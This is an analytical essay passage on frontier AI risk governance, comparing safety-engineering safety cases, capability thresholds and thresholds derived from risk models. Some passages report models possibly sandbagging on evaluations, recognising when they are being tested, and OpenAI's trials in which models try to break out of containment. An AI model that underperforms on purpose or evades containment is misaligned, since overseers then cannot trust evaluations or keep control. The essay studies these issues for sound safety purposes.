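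The gas vessel's engineers worked down from a limit on deaths to a protective system that fails on at most 0.002 of its demands. If they had started from a protective system they already owned and then argued that its failure rate was suitable, that rate would have had no connection to the operator's death.

DeepMind's wording can be read more charitably. Engineers do derive component targets, such as 0.002, from a higher-level claim. A developer could likewise start from a limit on catastrophic misuse and work out how robust the model's refusals have to be. This would not be circular as long as the limit came from elsewhere. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves blur the distinction between an overall limit and the targets derived from it, since they offer Safety Integrity Levels as an example of risk thresholds, although engineers derive the level from the threshold. Their objection therefore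 succeeds only where the developer has no independent limit, so it largely follows from the argument that there is nothing to pass.

The critics also disagree about what the top claim should look like. Khlaaf and Myers West fault developers for claiming that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the word or giving a figure. The sample argument by Feakins and colleagues starts with a similar goal, that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operating context. It gives large-scale, irreversible physical damage as an example of such impact but sets no probability, and its supporting evidence contains placeholders such as "X%". Feakins and colleagues consider qualitative arguments legitimate and expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly for AI.

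They argue that many safety cases for AI come too late, with the developer merely testing a finished model and failing to find a problem. Aerospace engineers test how propellers withstand bird strikes, but they regard an aircraft as safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and such tests confirm only a few of those decisions. For AI, the equivalent decisions would include the choice of training data, the training method and the way the company is organised.

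This applies to general-purpose models as much as to any other system, but the comparison with aircraft has a limit. Aerospace engineers know fairly well how a thicker spar or a second hydraulic line will change how an aircraft behaves. If Khlaaf is right that design settles only how a model learns, a record of careful design decisions is weaker evidence about a model than about an aircraft, and the assessment has to rely more on the tests at the end. Ziosi and colleagues go further and doubt whether safety cases suit such a fast-changing technology at all. They warn that a safety case loses value when risks are numerous and hard to model, and may then create a false sense of safety.

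### Tests of ability miss harm from ordinary failure

1. A system can harm people by doing an ordinary task badly as well as by doing a dangerous task well.
2. Capability evaluations look for the ability to do dangerous tasks.
3. Therefore a model that falls below every threshold may still do serious harm.

Khlaaf's skin classifier is dangerous because it is not good enough. For harms of this kind, a lower capability score indicates more risk, the reverse of how such scores are usually read. Ziosi and colleagues mention that language models perform worse, and less safely, in languages with little training text, which a score on an English-language biology benchmark would not reveal.

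They also describe harm that builds up gradually. A 16-year-old died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times across many separate chats. It is unclear from the conversations how much ChatGPT contributed to the death, but developers could easily miss this behaviour because they check many of their controls on short exchanges. No dangerous-capability threshold covers the behaviour, which required no rare skill.

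Safeguards against one danger can also make another worse. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a developer trains a model on human ratings to stop it from giving out information about weapons. The same training can make the model more likely to flatter users, which could reinforce prejudice or harm their mental health. Feakins and colleagues think somebody at the company should knowingly accept that side effect and record the decision. A company that tests only for help with weapons would miss the side effect.

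Developers can answer that they wrote their frontier safety frameworks for catastrophes and deal with everyday harm elsewhere. This is fair as long as nobody presents the framework as the reason a model is safe in general. The boundary between catastrophe and everyday harm is also less clear than it looks. Suppose a model's mistakes kill one user in five million each year. With 500 million users, that makes 100 deaths a year, but OpenAI's tier for more than 50 deaths in a single incident would never apply because each death is a separate event.

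People can see that such harm occurs without defining a use for the model, but they need a defined use to measure it. Counting missed cancers, for example, requires specifying the clinic, the patients and the correct diagnosis. Of the five arguments, this one has the remedy that depends most on a defined use, and it applies most directly to companies that build a general-purpose model into a medical or educational product.

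### What the critics would require before release

Khlaaf and Myers West want civil society, legislatures and courts to decide first how many deaths society will accept from a given use and whom that limit should protect. They follow the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr, who thought that technical experts in a democracy should estimate risks and let others decide whether to accept them.

The developer would then define the operating context and search for hazards with structured methods. Khlaaf's position on which methods to use has shifted. In 2023 she judged that hardware safety techniques did not suit AI, including fault trees, which trace an accident back to component failures. In 2025 she and Myers West listed fault trees among the established methods that developers were wrongly replacing with red-teaming. The two positions are compatible if fault trees cover only the conventional parts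 of a system, within a wider analysis of the whole system's behavior. Khlaaf allowed them roughly that role in 2023.

The developer would rate each hazard for severity and likelihood, reduce the worst ones, and turn each remedy into a binding safety requirement. It would then rate the hazards again, repeating the process until no undesirable risk remained. Feakins and colleagues would have the company keep a hazard log, a running list of every hazard and the action taken on it, and appoint a risk owner to decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The safety case would run from the system's development to its retirement. Trail of Bits also urged the American agency to treat auditor independence as essential.

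Capability tests would still serve as evidence in this process. Feakins and colleagues think developers are already well placed to do the rest, since they publish test results and describe their added safeguards. They also think the safety levels that AI companies have defined could become a counterpart to Safety Integrity Levels if industry standards supported them. But they consider deriving safety requirements one of the hardest tasks, because other industries derive theirs from regulations and standards that frontier AI does not yet have.

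The critics would reach different decisions about a general-purpose model ready for release today. Under Khlaaf's 2023 rule, the company could offer it only for the uses it had assessed. Feakins and colleagues would allow a public release if the company could document how it had controlled each hazardous event from the training data onwards. Khlaaf and Myers West would also ask whether the remaining risk was below a publicly agreed limit, which they leave to institutions that have not yet set one.

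## The developers' case that capability triggers are a workable proxy

Developers have to decide on their next model before any public body sets the limit that Khlaaf and Myers West ask for. They argue that a company can decide responsibly without that limit or an estimate of the probability of harm, as long as it watches for the right abilities and acts in time.

In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, the Frontier Model Forum explains the use of capability thresholds by comparing them with two alternatives. A risk threshold, expressed as the likelihood and severity of harm, is most directly linked to what happens to people, but companies can't yet estimate those quantities reliably. A limit on the computing power used in training is easy to measure but a poor guide, because a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless. Capability thresholds fall between the two. The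 Forum admits that capabilities are "an indirect proxy for risk" and may not reflect how people will use a system after its release. It expects risk thresholds to be a more direct basis for decisions if reliable ways of estimating risk appear. The dispute with safety engineers is therefore largely about what a company should do until then.

### Deep uncertainty

Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain when experts can't agree on the probabilities that matter to a decision, or on how to model them. The gas vessel's engineers faced ordinary uncertainty. They might have misjudged how often the pressure climbs too high, but they agreed on what to count, and enough years of plant records would correct the mistake. To estimate the risk of AI-assisted weapons, experts would have to agree on who might attempt an attack, what stops those people now, and how much an AI model would change that.

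The Forum avoids such estimates mainly because frontier AI has little accident history. Aviation regulators have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail, whereas frontier AI may fail in ways nobody has seen and affects society through interactions that are hard to model. The lack of data is a weaker reason for avoiding estimates of cyberattacks, which have a long record because criminals attack computer networks every day. Analysts have very little data on biological attacks by novices.

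Attackers also adapt to safeguards, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because the plant has installed a better backup. An attacker who finds one route blocked can look for another, wait for a better model or try to steal the current one. An estimate of how often attacks succeed under today's safeguards may therefore be wrong as soon as the safeguards change.

Models also change too quickly for slow studies. Anthropic reports in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing its rewritten policy, that laboratory trials of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that OpenAI cancelled Astra's planned successor less than a month after releasing Astra.

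### A rule that needs no forecast

Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an early and full account of how to act in this situation. He worked on the idea with METR in 2023, and he discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay release or development if those protections are not ready. People who expect the capability next year and people who never expect it can accept the same rule, because the sceptics expect it to require little of them beyond the testing.

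The rule therefore doesn't require a forecast of whether or when the capability will arrive, but it does require a judgment that, if it did, the protections' benefits would outweigh their downsides. Karnofsky acknowledges that this depends on the details of the risk, and he provisionally assumes it is true for his own example. Whoever chooses the threshold still faces uncertainty about the harm itself.

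Karnofsky described this work as "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that many of the tests in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two. Even so, his *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) suggested that releasing risk-management practices early and improving them through use may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. Safety engineers would not normally run a chemical plant on a prototype method, but the alternative that Khlaaf and Myers West describe may take decades to arrive.

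### What the absence of a capability rules out

In Karnofsky's worked example, a model crosses the threshold if its advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines someone with a college education, around $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could replace an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people able to make them.

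If the model lacks that ability, it can't cause harm by that route, however many people try. In the earlier illustration of uplift, the number of extra attacks a year was the number of attempts multiplied by the increase in the chance of success. If the increase is zero, there are no extra attacks, whether there are ten attempts or ten thousand. The best argument for the proxy, and a good one, is that the developer then doesn't need to know the number of attempts, which can't be estimated under deep uncertainty.

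Strictly, this works only if the model adds nothing to the chance of success. If testers can show only that it adds no more than 0.1 percentage points, ten attempts a year would add at most 0.01 expected successful attacks, but a thousand attempts could add one. The developer therefore still needs an upper limit on the number of attempts, though a rough limit is much easier to defend than an estimate.

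The argument also covers only harm that depends on the ability in question, so it does not rule out harm from a medical product that makes mistakes. Karnofsky doubts that if-then commitments suit risks that build up through many small incidents, and would rather have people notice and respond to those. The proxy can be too cautious for weapons. For example, restrictions on ordering synthetic DNA might make a biological weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice, so a model could cross the threshold while the danger stayed low.

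### Testing before release

A developer can test a model's abilities before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas checking a forecast of rare catastrophes could take decades. Karnofsky starts from an ideal uplift trial in which novices try to make and release a real weapon. Nobody could run that trial, but trials with harmless substitutes approximate it.

He also describes a cheaper design in which a human expert plays a future model. One group of novices can consult the expert through a messaging service, and a control group can't. Testers can learn from the conversations which steps are hardest and where advice helps most, and they can turn the novices' questions into automated tests. If novices do little better with the expert's help, a model that only matches the expert is less worrying than developers assumed.

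Most tests in 2024 were simpler still. Testers gave the model a task easier than the dangerous one, such as answering biology questions, and argued that a model that failed the easy task would also fail the hard one. A model that knows less biology than a person without AI is unlikely to be much use as a weapons adviser. This reasoning is sound, though limited, and it lets testers use quick, cheap tests to learn about an ability that nobody can test directly.

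### Leaving a margin

Protections against theft and misuse take time to build, so the Frontier Model Forum wants developers to set thresholds before they start developing a model. Karnofsky adds a buffer by having the developer act when tests suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before there is proof that it has arrived.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, question whether developers can rely on that buffer, because it depends on a milder warning ability appearing first and on testers looking often enough to see it. Suppose a developer tests its models after every fourfold increase in scale. If the dangerous ability appears at six times the scale of the warning ability, at least one test will fall between them. If it appears at three times the scale, the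 developer can pass both points between tests. Both abilities might also appear together, for instance because one improvement in training produced them both, and then more frequent testing wouldn't help.

Anthropic's experience supports the doubt. In 2024 it had to admit that its tests in one domain didn't establish the buffer it had promised. A missed warning matters less for misuse than for loss of control, because the developer can still test the finished model for misuse risks and decide not to release it, provided nobody steals it first. But a test at the end of training may come too late if the model itself might do harm during training or inside the company.

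### What outsiders can check

Another laboratory with access to the same model and tasks can repeat a capability test, but it can only argue about the inputs to an estimate that a model will contribute to one attack in 500 years. This makes capability triggers attractive to people who want to write rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asks the US Congress on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory "capability-based" regulation. Karnofsky thought in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not keep risks low, and that the approach would need qualified outside auditors and probably the force of law.

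Outsiders can check only what a company lets them see. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo may publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. The assessments initially cover the models' behaviour and the company's safeguards, so they don't yet provide an outside check on dangerous abilities.

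OpenAI's latest proposal would partly replace tests of particular abilities with a single measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports the figures that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November. On a logarithmic scale, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. He wants developers to agree on limits that they will not cross until they can monitor their models better. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed shared limits on capability in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).

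Perplexity is far easier to measure than uplift, but it is less directly related to harm. Pachocki himself lists serious weaknesses: laboratories use different texts, the score doesn't correspond to particular tasks, and a model can become more capable by reasoning step by step without its perplexity falling. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report that draws on TechCrunch, adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from the company's internal code.

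### Absence depends on how hard testers tried

Barnett and Thiergart's main objection is that a test result is only a lower bound, which OpenAI accepts about its own tests.

They support this with CyberSecEval 2, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, one kind of flaw. With better supporting software from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly. The first result alone would have suggested that the model was nearly harmless in this respect. Uplift tests measure only the increase that testers managed to produce, so the finding of zero uplift on which the argument from absence depends may only reflect the testers' failure to draw out the model's abilities.

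On misuse, developers can fairly reply that they need to know only what an attacker could get out of a model, not everything it could ever do. Testers can remove most refusals, train the model on dangerous tasks, and spend more on computing than a lone criminal could. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle if the testers are better than the attackers, although they thought the evaluations of 2024 fell short.

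The testers' advantage depends on attackers not having the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because anyone who has them can retrain the model much as the testers did. The advantage is also smaller against a government with its own specialists. The argument from absence is therefore strongest for novices and much weaker for the well-resourced teams described in Anthropic's higher weapons threshold.

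A model might also fail a test on purpose. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a system could recognise a hacking test and underperform. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. This is not evidence that Astra held back its abilities, but it makes a reassuring result harder to trust.

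Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Safety engineers can't completely rule out a vessel rupture either, and nobody should hold developers to a stricter standard. But engineers can quantify the remaining uncertainty, while testers have no agreed way to measure how hard they tried to elicit a capability.

### When the model passes the tests

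A model that fails a basic biology test probably can't advise a weapon-maker, but passing doesn't show that it can. As models improve, fewer of them fail, so easy tests provide reassurance about fewer models.

Anthropic reached this point with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer use them to make a strong argument that the risk is low, but the results don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It supported an extensive laboratory trial to resolve the question, but those results were ambiguous too. In October 2024, Anthropic had stopped specifying its tests in advance, and in 2026 it gave the broader explanation that the science of evaluation can't yet provide "dispositive answers".

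When developers can't determine what a model can do, they can still act by treating it as if it had the dangerous capability, as Anthropic did for biological weapons. This is a sensible precaution, but it shifts the question from what the model can do to whether the safeguards are strong enough, which capability triggers don't help answer.

Suppose the model does raise the chance of success by one percentage point, and safeguards defeat 99 of every 100 attempts to get its help. With ten attempts a year, the model adds 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.001 attacks a year. With a thousand attempts, it adds 0.1. Whether stopping 99 in 100 is enough depends on the number of attempts and on how many attacks society will tolerate. The developer could do without both figures while the model lacked the ability, but needs them once the model may have it, and the critics' objections then apply in full.

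### Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy

Anthropic originally hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments that a danger was real. It also hoped that governments would then help to organise protections that no single company could provide.

Anthropic reports that the thresholds worked best inside the company. They pushed it to build classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and to put its third level of protections into effect in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's. But the evidence about crossed thresholds was too uncertain to persuade anybody else, and government action was slow. Anthropic also came to doubt that it could meet the later requirements alone. It cites the research organisation RAND, which considers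 its own highest security standard for model weights "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop the most capable state attackers.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, point out another problem with the old rules. Crossing a threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. That incentive matters a great deal if the finding depends on how hard the company's own testers tried. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, especially the loss of the commitment to pause, which they think makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to prefer openness about the company's constraints over promises it wouldn't keep, though they note that Anthropic still largely reports on itself.

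The ambiguity of the tests explains only part of the rewrite. It supports arguing from several kinds of evidence, as the new Risk Reports do, but it is a poor reason to drop the promise to pause, because a company that can't tell whether it has crossed a line could wait until it knows. The decision to drop that promise rests on the separate claim that pausing while competitors continue would make the world less safe.

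### OpenAI's safety cases as an aspiration

OpenAI made the clearest concession to the engineers in September 2026, when it called safety cases "an aspirational north star". But it doubts that it can make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Unlike aircraft engineers, who choose the parts of what they certify, AI developers learn some of what they have built only after training it.

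The guidelines it published with that statement rely very little on the model lacking a capability. They cover training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring what it does. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use inside the company or public release. OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to set levels at which this would block further progress.

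The journalist 卜 describes the review procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone outside the training team looks for flaws in the safety case, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report that the team must answer. Senior leaders in research and safety, including the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically. The dissenting report comes close to what safety engineers ask for, although its author still works for the company.

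By November OpenAI counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced, but it admitted that it couldn't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. It therefore trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. These trials show only that those models didn't find a way out with the methods they tried, and a capability test that a model fails has the same weakness.

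## The case for deriving capability thresholds from a risk model

Once a model may have a dangerous ability, its developer has to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and that depends on how much harm society will accept. Some AI governance researchers would therefore keep the tests and the capability thresholds, but derive the thresholds from a limit on harm that is written down first. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a GovAI paper, gives an early and full account of this position. It recommends that companies define how much risk is too much, use that limit to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions.

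Like the Frontier Model Forum, Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates highly unreliable, and test results a more reliable but indirect measure of risk. If a company uses the risk limit to design its capability thresholds, it can debate the estimates long before a release, and its staff then only have to compare test results with the thresholds. Koessler and colleagues would also let risk estimates directly inform major decisions, in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date.

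### From a limit to a threshold

In the first of the derivation's three steps, a company defines the limit, for example that the likelihood of criminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. It has to specify which scenarios the limit covers and over what period. A limit that covers fewer scenarios should be stricter, because those scenarios account for only part of the total risk. American regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. The period matters because a limit on harm within twelve months would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

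Next, the company builds a risk model, an explicit chain of steps from the AI model's ability to the harm. For a biological weapon, the steps might be having the idea, developing the weapon and releasing it. Ideally the risk model covers every route to harm, but Koessler and colleagues accept that a company may have to start with a few important ones.

Finally, the company looks for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit. It can use data on past incidents and near misses, and check how much the result changes when an input changes.

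Developers already do part of this risk modelling when they write threat scenarios. But Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that was. Neglecting likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have improved its defences. Developers could therefore also benefit from deriving thresholds from a risk model.

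### A derivation with invented numbers

Every figure in this example is invented. Suppose that ten groups a year attempt a biological attack, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI. The baseline is then

10 × 0.0001 = 0.001 successful attacks a year,

or one in a thousand years. Suppose also that a regulator tolerates at most another 0.001 a year because of an AI model. Here it helps to express uplift as a multiple, so that an uplift of 2 means that the model doubles an attacker's chance of success. A model with an uplift of *u* adds 0.001 × (*u* − 1) attacks a year. That stays within the limit as long as *u* is no more than 2, so the capability threshold is a doubling.

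If safeguards stop 90% of the added risk, only a tenth of it remains. The condition becomes 0.1 × 0.001 × (*u* − 1) ≤ 0.001, and the uplift may be as high as 11. Without safeguards, but with a baseline chance of 1 in 1,000, the baseline is 0.01 attacks a year and the uplift may not exceed 1.1. In general, the largest permitted uplift is

1 + tolerated addition ÷ (attempts × baseline chance × share of added risk that gets past the safeguards).

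| Invented case | Baseline attacks a year | Added risk stopped | Largest permitted uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.001 | None | 2 times |
| Good safeguards | 0.001 | 90% | 11 times |
| Slightly worse safeguards | 0.001 | 80% | 6 times |
| Baseline chance ten times higher | 0.01 | None | 1.1 times |
| Ten times as many attempts | 0.01 | None | 1.1 times |

Anyone who thinks a threshold of 2 is too strict has to point to an input to the risk model and offer a better one. Critics of Anthropic's threshold, which a model reaches if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, can only argue about what "significantly" means.

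The threshold can also be no more certain than its least certain input. There is so little data on such attacks that two experts could reasonably put the baseline chance at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The first estimate would allow a model to double the attackers' chances, while the second would limit the improvement to 10%. The regulator's 0.001 is exact because the regulator chose it, but that doesn't make the threshold any more certain.

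Checking a model against a threshold expressed as an absolute increase in each attempt's chance of success still requires an estimate of the baseline chance. The model is allowed to add 1 in 10,000 whether the baseline is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, but no uplift trial could detect so small a change. A trial measures how much more often novices complete one stage of the work, and converting that into a change in the chance that a whole attack succeeds depends on the baseline.

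Some derived thresholds also depend on differences too small to test. Suppose a quarter of novices complete a stage without the model. By a standard calculation, a trial with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect needs fewer than 60 people per group to detect a doubling of that rate, but nearly 5,000 per group to detect a 1.1-fold increase.

### Pairing abilities with safeguards

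A capability threshold means little without a stated level of protection, because the permitted uplift rises from 2 to 11 when safeguards stop 90% of the added risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people at the research organisation SaferAI, builds its proposal around pairing the two. A company starts with a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk it undertakes not to exceed. It then chooses key risk indicators, such as a model's score on certain tasks, and key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches a given value on a risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a given value on a control indicator. If they can't, development stops until they can.

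In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They admit in a footnote that establishing such links between abilities and risks remains difficult. They suggest asking experts which tasks a model would have to perform to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks would form a benchmark whose score relates to a real-world risk.

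Control indicators cover protection against theft, resistance to misuse, and evidence that a capable model won't cause harm of its own accord. A company could measure resistance to misuse by counting how many conversations get past its safeguards each month. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues knew of no method that gave strong assurance on the last point for large language models. They note that developers often have few effective safeguards for the worst risks, and in practice can mainly vary how capable the model is.

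Campos and colleagues would also have a company divide the total risk tolerance among different dangers. The separate risks would then have to add up to no more than that total, even when a model falls just short of several thresholds at once.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third. This is useful for planning, but a company could exploit it. Suppose the finished model in the invented example has an uplift of 21 and its safeguards stop 90% of the added risk. It adds 0.1 × 0.001 × 20 = 0.002 attacks a year, which is twice the limit. The company could improve the safeguards to stop 95%, or announce that it tolerates 0.002. The second choice derives the limit from the system, which is the reversal that Khlaaf and Myers West object to. Campos and colleagues think regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance, and they want companies to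 do most of the work before the final training run, when there is less commercial pressure.

### The Berkeley thresholds

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley propose thresholds that developers could use sooner. They aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and set them cautiously to allow for uncertainty. The thresholds cover eight categories of risk, including discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption, which developers' frameworks mostly leave out.

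For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, they would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it raises an adversary's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack. They would do the same if it takes a non-expert halfway to expert performance and the improvement is at least ten points. They set these thresholds below expert level to leave a margin of safety, especially for models whose weights the developer intends to publish. If the uncertainty range of a trial result reaches the threshold, they would have the developer run a larger study.

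Developers could start using these rules fairly quickly, but an increase of 25 percentage points doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk. Raising the success rate at one stage of an attack from 50% to 75% multiplies the chance that the whole attack succeeds by 1.5, assuming that the other stages don't change. Raising it from 5% to 30% multiplies that chance by six. Under the invented limit of 2, the first increase would be acceptable and the second would not. Raman and colleagues write that developers should ideally supplement the thresholds with an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood. Their proposal is therefore better described as a cautious set of capability thresholds that somebody could later connect to a risk limit.

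### An attempt at a real derivation

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to make that connection for cyberattacks. They estimate harm by multiplying the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success, then adjusting for how widely the developer releases the model. With their central figures, the added harm from a model of roughly the ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would stay below $1 billion a year only if access controls cut attackers' effective use of it to about 1.5% of what full public access would allow. They thus derive a required level of safeguards from a limit on harm, as Campos and colleagues want.

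Most of the inputs are the researchers' own assumptions, though, and they present the percentage as illustrative. The $1 billion figure comes from a Californian law, where it applies to a single incident, whereas their estimate covers all incidents in a year.

The capability threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on this calculation, and they say it would stand even if their harm figures changed. A developer would have to add safeguards once a model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. No model before 2026 had completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any number. Even for cyberattacks, where they had more data, they based the threshold on an observed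 jump in ability and used the harm estimate only to help explain why the jump mattered.

Their review of possible tests also shows how quickly a benchmark score can become useless as a threshold. They rejected Cybench because models already scored about 93% on it, far above the 60% in the previous year's fictional example. Other researchers are working on better inputs. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, sets out a six-step method for modelling cyber risk.

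### What the European code requires

The European Union has put parts of this approach into the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models that the EU's AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Markus Anderljung, one of Koessler's co-authors, and Marta Ziosi, lead author on *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, were among the vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the Code. Signing is voluntary and helps companies demonstrate that they meet their duties under the Act, but it is not conclusive evidence that they do. The European Commission gained the power to enforce those duties in August 2026.

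Signatories must carry out a full assessment at least before they put a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks and write scenarios for each, analyse the risks, and determine whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the company adds safeguards and begins again from the first step. For each risk, the analysis has five parts:

- information that doesn't depend on the model, such as historical incidents and market analyses;
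- evaluations of the model;
- modelling of the risk;
- an estimate of the risk;
- monitoring after release.

A test score alone doesn't satisfy the Code, because risk modelling and risk estimation are duties separate from testing. The Code also refers to the AI Act's definition of risk, which is based on the probability and severity of harm, as in safety engineering.

Signatories must describe and justify their criteria for accepting risk, including a set of risk tiers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these tiers must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and set in advance. Signatories must state in broad terms which safeguards they would need at each tier. They must also estimate when a model will pass the highest tier their models have reached so far, and this estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. The EU's AI Office receives the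 unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation.

The Code thus keeps capability thresholds but requires companies to justify them and to estimate the risk. According to CSET, companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although setting the criteria beforehand should prevent them from adjusting their tolerance just before a release. They can still revise the framework between releases if they record how and why. A regulator can therefore check a company's reasoning, but if the company openly sets a high tolerance and keeps to it, the Code gives no figure for judging whether that tolerance is too high.

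### Objections from the developers' side

Developers can object that this method brings back the estimates they adopted capability thresholds to avoid. Koessler and colleagues agree that unreliable estimates are its main limitation. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a meeting during the 2025 AI Action Summit where some participants raised the problems of scarce incident data and AI's huge range of uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing limits for it. That is a reason to start discussing limits for AI, but it doesn't provide the missing estimates.

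A derived threshold might do harm by making a guess look like a calculation. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to produce conveniently low estimates. They suggest having regulators check the figures, or having a different assessor estimate each stage of an attack so that no single assessor controls the final result.

The method does preserve the developers' argument from absence, because a model that adds nothing has an uplift of 1, which is within the limit in every row of the table. For models with an uplift above 1, developers already accept some level of risk when they choose their safeguards, as Campos and colleagues point out, but outsiders can't see what that level is.

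### Objections from the engineers' side

Safety engineers are likely to find the limit too weak, because Koessler and colleagues want it to inform decisions without determining them. They would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own estimates show to be too loose, if the capability brings substantial benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimates. The engineers of the gas vessel did not have that option. Some discretion is reasonable, since a strict rule based on very poor estimates would be arbitrary, but the company that wants to release the model shouldn't be the only one to exercise it. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a company that exceeds the limit could have to notify its board or a regulator, which might also have a veto. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that independent bodies should help set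 the thresholds as well as check them.

A risk model with only a few scenarios is also a poor substitute for hazard analysis, because it assigns zero risk to any route to harm that nobody thought of. Campos and colleagues partly address this by requiring open-ended red-teaming, in which experts look for dangers outside the known categories and update the risk model if they find any. Red-teaming would miss dangers that appear only after release, so they also want monitoring to continue.

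The baseline can undermine a limit even when the other inputs are right. The invented example compares a model with a world without AI. If each developer instead compares its model with the best one available, and applies the doubling rule each time, ten releases can multiply an attacker's chances by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The expected number of attacks would rise from one in a thousand years to about one a year, even though every release followed the rule. Raman and colleagues warn of this kind of exponential growth. Koessler and colleagues add that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to. A fixed baseline prevents the compounding. Anthropic's October 2024 policy, for example, used the information on the web around 2023. But a fixed baseline doesn't limit the combined risk from several companies that each use up the full allowance.

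## Whether a dangerous capability counts as a hazard

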